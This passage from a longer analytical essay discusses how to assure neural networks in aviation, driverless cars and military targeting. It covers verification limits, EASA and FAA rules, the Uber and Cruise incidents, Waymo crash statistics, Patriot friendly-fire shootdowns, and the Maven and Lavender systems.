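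Suppose a network has to recognise runways in camera images. The requirement would be that the network outputs "runway" for every image that shows one. Proving this requires a formula over pixel values that defines the set of all such images. Nobody can write that formula, because it would have to include runways that are wet, covered in snow or seen at dusk, and exclude roads and canals. Aravantinos and Diehl made the same argument about pedestrians, adding that anyone who could write such a formula could use it instead of a network.

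Researchers usually prove only that no small change to the pixels of one correctly classified photograph, say of a runway, changes how the network classifies it. This is useful protection against adversarial examples, but the proof does not cover a photograph of the same runway in fog, because fog changes the pixels far more.

In the taxiway benchmark, a neural network steers an aircraft using camera images. To verify it, researchers trained a second network to generate such images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined the two networks, so a verifier only had to handle these four inputs. The resulting properties are meaningful because they link the aircraft's position to its steering, but they hold only for images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce a puddle that reflects the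 sun, for example, the proof does not cover that case. Somebody must therefore show by other means that the generated images are close enough to real ones.

### EASA's learning assurance

Where nobody can write a formal property, regulators have to rely on other evidence, including how the developers built the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The current guidance is a concept paper whose second issue appeared on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Aviation engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing going up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the diagram a W.

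Its main demands can be compared for the collision networks and a runway detector:

| | What the developer must show | Collision networks | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are complete and representative of the operational design domain | The table covers the whole range of distances, angles and speeds | Images have to cover weather, light, seasons and types of runway |
| Training | The team has recorded and justified its choices | Records include the cost function that preserved the order of the advice | Records also include who labelled each image |
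| Generalisation | Performance holds for inputs outside the training data, with a figure to support it | Proofs and comparison with the table | Tests on separate images |
| Explainability | Engineers, investigators and operators each get the information they need | Distance, angle and the five scores | Probably a post-hoc explanation |

Generalisation is where the two differ most. For the runway detector, a team can use a standard statistical bound. If it tests the network on n images chosen independently from the conditions of use, then with confidence 1 − δ the true error rate is no higher than

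```
measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

Suppose the network makes errors on 1 per cent of 10,000 images. With 99.9 per cent confidence (δ = 0.001), the second term of the bound is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true error rate is below 2.9 per cent. Reducing that term to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 million images. The bound also fails if the images don't represent real conditions, which is why EASA's data requirements come first. A proof about ACAS Xu doesn't depend on that assumption, because it covers every input in its range.

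EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The EU AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law but requires aviation rules to take account of its demands on high-risk systems. EASA's response, proposal NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" and is meant to keep safety at its current level. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and gave the public three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to specific areas of aviation. The maker of a collision avoidance system therefore cannot tell from the first proposal alone which rules to follow. EASA does not regulate military aircraft, so an air force would adopt the requirements only by choice.

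### The joint standard and the FAA's roadmap

Regulators usually specify what a manufacturer must achieve and leave the detailed method to industry standards, such as DO-178C for conventional software. The equivalent for machine learning is a single document, numbered ARP6983 by the engineering society SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment. A joint committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. The committee first published a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which outlined what a new standard would need.

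The draft went out for comment in August 2025, with a mid-September deadline, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. Even on that schedule, the standard would have taken seven years to produce.

EUROCAE lists a target date of June 2027 for a companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The report is meant to analyze gaps in the standard, which suggests that the first edition does not fully cover this kind of training. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of correct scores, so this problem does not apply to them.

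Older standards partly limit what a network may do. DO-178C sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety). The lower levels do not require software to be traceable to detailed requirements, a link that training breaks. A network that predicts when a pump will need replacing is therefore much easier to approve under existing rules than one that steers an aircraft away from another. In 2018, Julian and colleagues described neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented.

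EASA also sets limits based on how much authority the software has. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Waller's slides list advanced automation as a later extension of the guidance. ACAS Xu could fall into either category with the same networks and proofs. It assists a person if it advises a remote pilot who makes the turn, but it acts alone if it turns the aircraft itself because the radio link has failed.

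The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan that sets no requirements. It favours starting with lower-risk uses, extending them gradually as experience grows, and relying on industry standards where possible. The FAA and EASA therefore depend on much the same technical work, and the joint committee presented its draft at an FAA meeting. The agencies differ more in scope, since EASA's proposal covers human factors and ethics as well as assurance, whereas the FAA concentrates on safety. EASA gives manufacturers more detail, but also more obligations that they may find it hard to show they have met, such as adequate explainability.

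EASA and the FAA both treat learning during operation as a separate problem. EASA's concept paper covers models whose weights are frozen at approval, and the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. The collision networks show why this is sensible. A team that retrains them on the ground can repeat all 186 checks overnight and withhold the new version if any fails. If a network adjusted its own weights in flight, its proofs would no longer apply after the first change.

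## Driverless cars: crash logs and mileage statistics

Formal verification cannot show that a driverless car will recognise every pedestrian, for the same reason that it cannot cover every runway, so confidence in these cars has to come from other evidence. Investigators can use a car's logs to reconstruct a crash, and statisticians can compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers over many millions of miles.

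### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the system's behaviour from its log. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows, slightly shortened:

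| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
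| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. But software needs at least two positions, and the time between them, to estimate an object's speed. Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it was left with one position and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the system to collect more positions, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The system never labelled her a pedestrian,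 and the goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if a deceleration of up to 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

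A car travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, needs 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s². Herzberg was about 22 metres away. If the car had immediately braked that hard, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph instead of 39. The actual reduction in speed would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had limited how quickly they could do so. Still, the rule prevented hard braking precisely when a collision was certain but its severity was not.

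### What came from the log and what came from elsewhere

The driving log was only one of the investigators' sources:

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| When the system detected Herzberg, how it labelled her and why it did not brake | Driving log and Uber's description of the design |
| The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds | Camera facing the operator |
| Her phone account was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records, which police obtained |
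| She was not using the car's tablet, as she had told investigators | Tablet log |
| Uber rarely checked the videos of its operators and had no dedicated safety manager | Interviews and company documents |
| An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity | Visibility and braking tests at the site |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 simulated variations | Volvo's simulations |

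The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. An investigator with only the driving log would have found a software fault but missed the management decisions that made that fault so dangerous, such as removing the second employee from each car about five months before the crash.

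Investigators could not tell from the log why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. They did not need to know, because the worst faults were in ordinary design rules, which engineers could read and change. Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changed and allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Object recognition will always make some errors, so a design that tolerates a wrong label may be more useful than an explanation of the error.

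The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation. According to NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators found that the speeds were consistent with the Volvo's own recorders, but they could not check the labels and predicted paths in the same way because Volvo's pedestrian detection was off.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

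On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise later explained that the car did this because it had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Cruise worked out within hours that its car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. By 6:28, staff had a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras. More than 100 employees, including some who attended that day's meetings with officials, knew about the dragging before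 the meetings.

In those meetings, Cruise's staff planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise did discuss the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, received a copy of the video the same day. But NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports on 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November.

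| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and regular safety reports for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

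The $112,500 penalty was the maximum the utilities commission could impose, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission asked it in a ruling to explain why it should not pay the higher amount.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. But it had interviewed only Cruise's side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the company accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, but this admission still seems to be stronger evidence than a review that Cruise and its owner commissioned.

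Cruise had excellent traceability. Its engineers could reconstruct the car's movements by the next morning, but what regulators learned depended on what employees chose to write and say. Hashes and Merkle trees would not have helped, because nobody altered the video. A transparency rule therefore has to specify who receives the record and how soon. It also has to require a plain written account of anything that made an injury worse, because a regulator given only a video must find the important seconds unaided. NHTSA's order partly does this by requiring Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.

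### The rule of three

Crash logs can't show how often a car will crash in future. A regulator needs a failure rate to estimate that. The rate is still unknown for a system that has not yet failed, but a simple rule gives its upper limit.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

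```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n
```

With no failures in 300 trials, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

For cars, each mile can count as a trial. If human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, a company needs 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

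Even good systems can fail this test by bad luck:

| True death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

The rule also assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same throughout. If engineers retrain the network halfway, the earlier miles are evidence about a different system. Strictly, the mileage count should then restart from zero, which is impractical for any company that updates its software.

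### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Although this is almost exactly the distance in the calculation, it does not settle the question of deaths. The national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo's analysis covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. It also combines many software versions. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately, so it compares more common outcomes:

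| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

In its announcement, Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. That implies about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault and an injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

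Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on it. The airbag figures, which have no such correction, show a similar gap.

The comparison still does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo also cites, partly addresses this. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

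Outside researchers broadly agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they report a smaller reduction. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, but in Austin the rate was higher than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. Both results may be right, because they cover different periods and the institute's measure includes crashes without injuries.

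Crash data also miss some kinds of harm. The Verge Today (2026) mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report.

For injuries on city streets, crash and mileage data are strong evidence, and a car's performance in use can reasonably substitute for an explanation of how its software works. A passenger doesn't need to know why each weight in the model has its value, just as a patient doesn't need to know how aspirin works. This substitution is reasonable because the cars make an enormous number of trips in similar conditions, crashes are hard to overlook, and federal rules require companies to report them. Waymo publishes its data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

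### Freeways and recalls

The statistics apply only to the types of road in the comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts had noted in July that the cars in the data travelled only on pre-mapped urban roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. According to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

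These failures would not have changed the 82 per cent figure even if Waymo had included freeways, because the cars hit nothing. But a car that drives into a closed section of freeway could easily kill a road worker, and a regulator who waited for the crash rate to rise would act too late. California seems right to have treated the near misses as evidence in themselves.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

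A safety case combines engineering evidence and road statistics in one argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover. The standard does not prescribe a minimum mileage or particular tests. The developer must state its safety claims, explain why the evidence supports each one, and address long lists of hazards and common mistakes. An independent assessor then checks the case.

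The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal in use that a claim is false. A safety case for Uber's test cars might have included these entries:

| Claim | Evidence before road testing | Indicator on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The system predicts where people will walk | Track tests with people crossing in many places | How often a tracked object's label changes |
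| The operator will take over in an emergency | Training records and reaction tests | Share of driving time spent looking away from the road |
| The braking delay does not make injuries worse | Simulated emergencies with and without it | Emergencies in which the delay began |

Uber's crash statistics were little help in predicting the fatal Tempe crash. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and that crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. But the NTSB found that the operator of the car that killed Herzberg had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving that night. Uber had cameras facing its operators and could have measured this throughout the fleet. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could therefore have disproved the first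 two claims in the table before the crash.

Pre-release evidence and road data make up for each other's weaknesses. New software has no road mileage when it is released, so the developer has to rely on simulations, track tests and development records. Road data then show whether those methods predicted the crash rate correctly. Waymo says it makes a safety case before release and later checks it against crash statistics. If the predictions hold over many releases, there is good reason to trust them for the next release on similar streets, but less reason to do so on a freeway.

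A safety case can still be persuasive when the product is unsafe. The developer chooses the claims and may leave out a hazard, such as a freeway closure, because nobody thought of it. UL's lists and the independent assessor reduce this risk, but US law does not require a company to follow the standard. A regulator who never sees the case is in much the same position as those who relied on Cruise's written reports.

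### Why mileage does not work for weapons

Waymo can use its cars' driving record as evidence of their safety, but a defence ministry would find it hard to do the same for an opaque targeting network, first because of the number of trials needed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network wrongly approves fewer than one target in 10,000, an army would need 30,000 decisions without an error. Waymo's cars can drive millions of miles in ordinary traffic in a week, but most weapons spend years in storage. Trials on a range can add to the count, but 30,000 passes over the same desert are far from independent and provide little evidence about how the network would perform in a city.

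Measuring an error rate also requires someone to recognise the errors. A car crash leaves damage and usually a witness. After a military strike, the attacker may have no access to the site, and may record a dead farmer as a dead soldier. If half of the errors go unnoticed, the measured error rate will be half the true one, and a small sample may contain no recorded errors.

Updates reduce the count further. A network that makes 100 recommendations a day makes about 3,000 in a month. Even a month without errors supports an upper bound of only one error in 1,000 recommendations. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, the network might change just as this evidence becomes useful. A safety case can justify carrying over some of the old evidence if the developer has good records of what changed.

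The enemy is the hardest problem, because an opponent can choose which inputs the network receives. Suppose a network misidentifies 0.1 per cent of ordinary vehicles but 40 per cent of those with a certain pattern of netting:

| Share of vehicles with the netting | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 0.14% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 40% ≈ 20% |

The network's weights are the same in both rows. An enemy that finds the weakness can raise the error rate more than a hundredfold in a week by buying netting. Other drivers may cut in front of a Waymo or block it, but drivers in general are not trying to make it fail.

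Statistics remain useful for the parts of a weapon that an enemy cannot easily influence, such as how often a fuse fails in storage or a drone's engine stops. For target recognition, a better test is to give a skilled opposing team access to the network and measure how long it takes them to find inputs that fool it. The result depends on the team's skill, so it does not give an error rate for combat, but the test gives the owner a chance to find such inputs before an enemy does.

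## Systems that propose or choose targets: Patriot, Maven and Lavender

Accumulated use can't prove that a targeting system is reliable, so armies usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. How many that person catches depends largely on what the screen shows and how long they have to look at it. The US Army learned this in 2003 from the Patriot missile system, which classified targets using hand-written rules.

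### The Tornado that matched a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this happened. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base. The board of inquiry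 concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A simplified rule of this kind, with invented numbers, might be:

```
if   speed > 400 knots
and  descent > 3,000 feet per minute
and  course points at the battery
and  no IFF reply
then label = "anti-radiation missile"
```

A programmer can read this rule and see that a descending jet with a broken transponder would meet it. Instead of the rule, the crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. Under a rule like this, a track that barely met each limit would produce the same symbol as an obvious missile.

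The battery queried the track and got no IFF reply. This probably seemed to confirm the label, but it was not independent evidence, because the computer's criteria already treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.

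The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked wider airspace information that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to American Forces Press Service (2004).

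The US National Academies, cited by Marijan, distinguish display transparency, which gives an operator a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which accounts for its output afterwards. Investigators could explain the Patriot's error because they could compare the Tornado's flight with the written criteria. The crew needed display transparency. A line beside the symbol showing which criteria the track had met, and by how much, might have given them a reason to hesitate.

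### Two errors among millions of observations

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, about 60 Patriot units operated alongside 41,000 coalition flights and engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. For example, if there were two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms. Together with the nine real missiles, that would make eleven targets, of which two, or 18 per cent, would be false.

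Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft. In early April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of this second case. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, explains that Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

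After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

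Under the system's rules, the officer's order amounted to an order to fire. He did not realize this when he gave it, because he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, notes that operational tests had already identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault and the Army had not included it in operator training. The IFF system had also performed poorly in many exercises. Operators and pilots knew about most of these identification problems, but the military had never fixed them properly. Pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft.

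The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews must learn when the system can be wrong, but he doubts that people can supervise it reliably, because they are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

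A person can also introduce an error that the machine has not made. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing readings. One of the system's engineers had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this rate.

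### What Maven's image models do

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, detects many more kinds of object than Patriot, which detects only a few kinds in the sky. Maven's image models find and label objects on the ground, such as vehicles, in drone video and satellite imagery, because there is more of it than analysts can watch. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the company Palantir, puts these detections on a map with other intelligence.

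CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user strikes a target with Maven. The system proposes a possible target by showing it in a yellow box. The user selects it and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The system can rank the weapons, but the user orders the attack and then watches the result. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

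In one reported set of tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Deserts were over-represented in the training data, and accuracy was lower in other surroundings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the algorithms performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Filling such gaps is laborious because training a single algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images. CSIS describes dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

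A single percentage also doesn't show the rate of false alarms, which matters most to civilians. Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers and 10,000 other vehicles. A model that finds 60 per cent of the launchers and mislabels 1 per cent of the other vehicles will label 106 vehicles as launchers, and 100 of those labels will be wrong. Raising the detection rate to 84 per cent would add two or three correct labels but remove none of the wrong ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would cut the number of wrong labels from 100 to one.

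Targeting also requires finer distinctions than most intelligence work. Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the US agency for satellite intelligence, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck. But for a strike, the difference between two models of Russian tank can matter legally and operationally. Labels that distinguish such similar models are hard to obtain and go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment.

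### Where the saved time goes

The gains in speed are large. In the Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, troops found an inflatable tank in satellite images and passed its location to a missile unit. That transfer took more than 12 hours, according to Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. C4ISRNET reports that an Army general has since put the transfer time at under one minute. These figures measure how fast units pass on a target's location, not how carefully anyone examined the target.

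Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison concerns efficiency, and the smaller team was working in exercises, against practice targets. During the exercises, soldiers also noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it.

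Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72,000 seconds of working time in that hour, or 72 seconds per target. If two people had to check each target, each would have 36 seconds, while the Patriot crew had about a minute for one target.

Speed need not shorten the review, however. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On that estimate, a 100-minute task includes three minutes of analysis. If software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, an analyst could use the same 100 minutes to analyse one target for 93 minutes or ten targets for three minutes each, depending on what commanders ask for.

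Intelligence analysts do not always defer to the machine. Pierson complains that they repeat its work by hand even where models outperform people. One reason is that they answer personally for their judgments. Patriot crews, by contrast, had learned to trust the software and fire early. Automation bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on an organisation's incentives, which a better display would not change.

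### The allegations about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military database that reportedly rates people instead of recognising objects. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call reported, citing unnamed sources, that the army had used it in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the main allegations, Lavender gave people scores from 1 to 100, the army considered it about 90 per cent accurate, and officers checked its choices in seconds.

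According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the intelligence behind each name. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said the usual check took about 20 seconds, just to make sure the target was male. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at night when they were at home with their families.

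The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied having any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one, and called its information systems merely tools for analysts. Four days later, according to UPI (2024), a spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

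The dispute is therefore mostly about what Lavender does and how officers use it, rather than whether it exists. The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems separately told the Washington Post that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist. The claims about 20-second checks and 10 per cent errors are less certain. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

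The same three people listed factors that could raise a score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number. The last two suggest a serious risk of distribution shift. Few people move house every month in peacetime, but in a war families flee repeatedly and lose or share phones, so a pattern that once pointed to militants could become common among civilians. An accuracy figure from before the war, or from its first weeks, might soon have been wrong.

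### What 90 per cent would mean

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, 3,700 people should not have been on the list. The Lieber Institute similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The calculation depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that "90 per cent accurate" describes the people on the list. The phrase could also mean that the system classifies 90 per cent of everyone correctly, which would be far worse. Suppose it scored a million people, of whom 40,000 were militants (both invented figures):

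| Meaning of "90 per cent" | Militants marked | Others marked | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of those on the list are militants | 33,300 | 3,700 | 10% |
| 90% of each group is classified correctly | 36,000 | 96,000 | 73% |

The reported total fits the first reading better, because the second would produce a list of 132,000 names. Under the first reading, the system correctly left out 99.6 per cent of the people who were not militants, but an error rate that low across a population can still put thousands of the wrong people on a list.

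The calculation also assumes that someone measured the 10 per cent error rate properly. If officers had checked a random sample of 300 names and found 30 errors, the number of people wrongly marked could still range from roughly 2,400 to 5,000 through chance alone. The true number could fall outside that range if the sample was biased or the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software. The error rate also depends on the definition of a militant, because an army might count a Hamas police officer or a former member as a correct result.

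The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of people marked, not people killed. The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified militant at home could still kill a family, which Lavender's accuracy does not measure.

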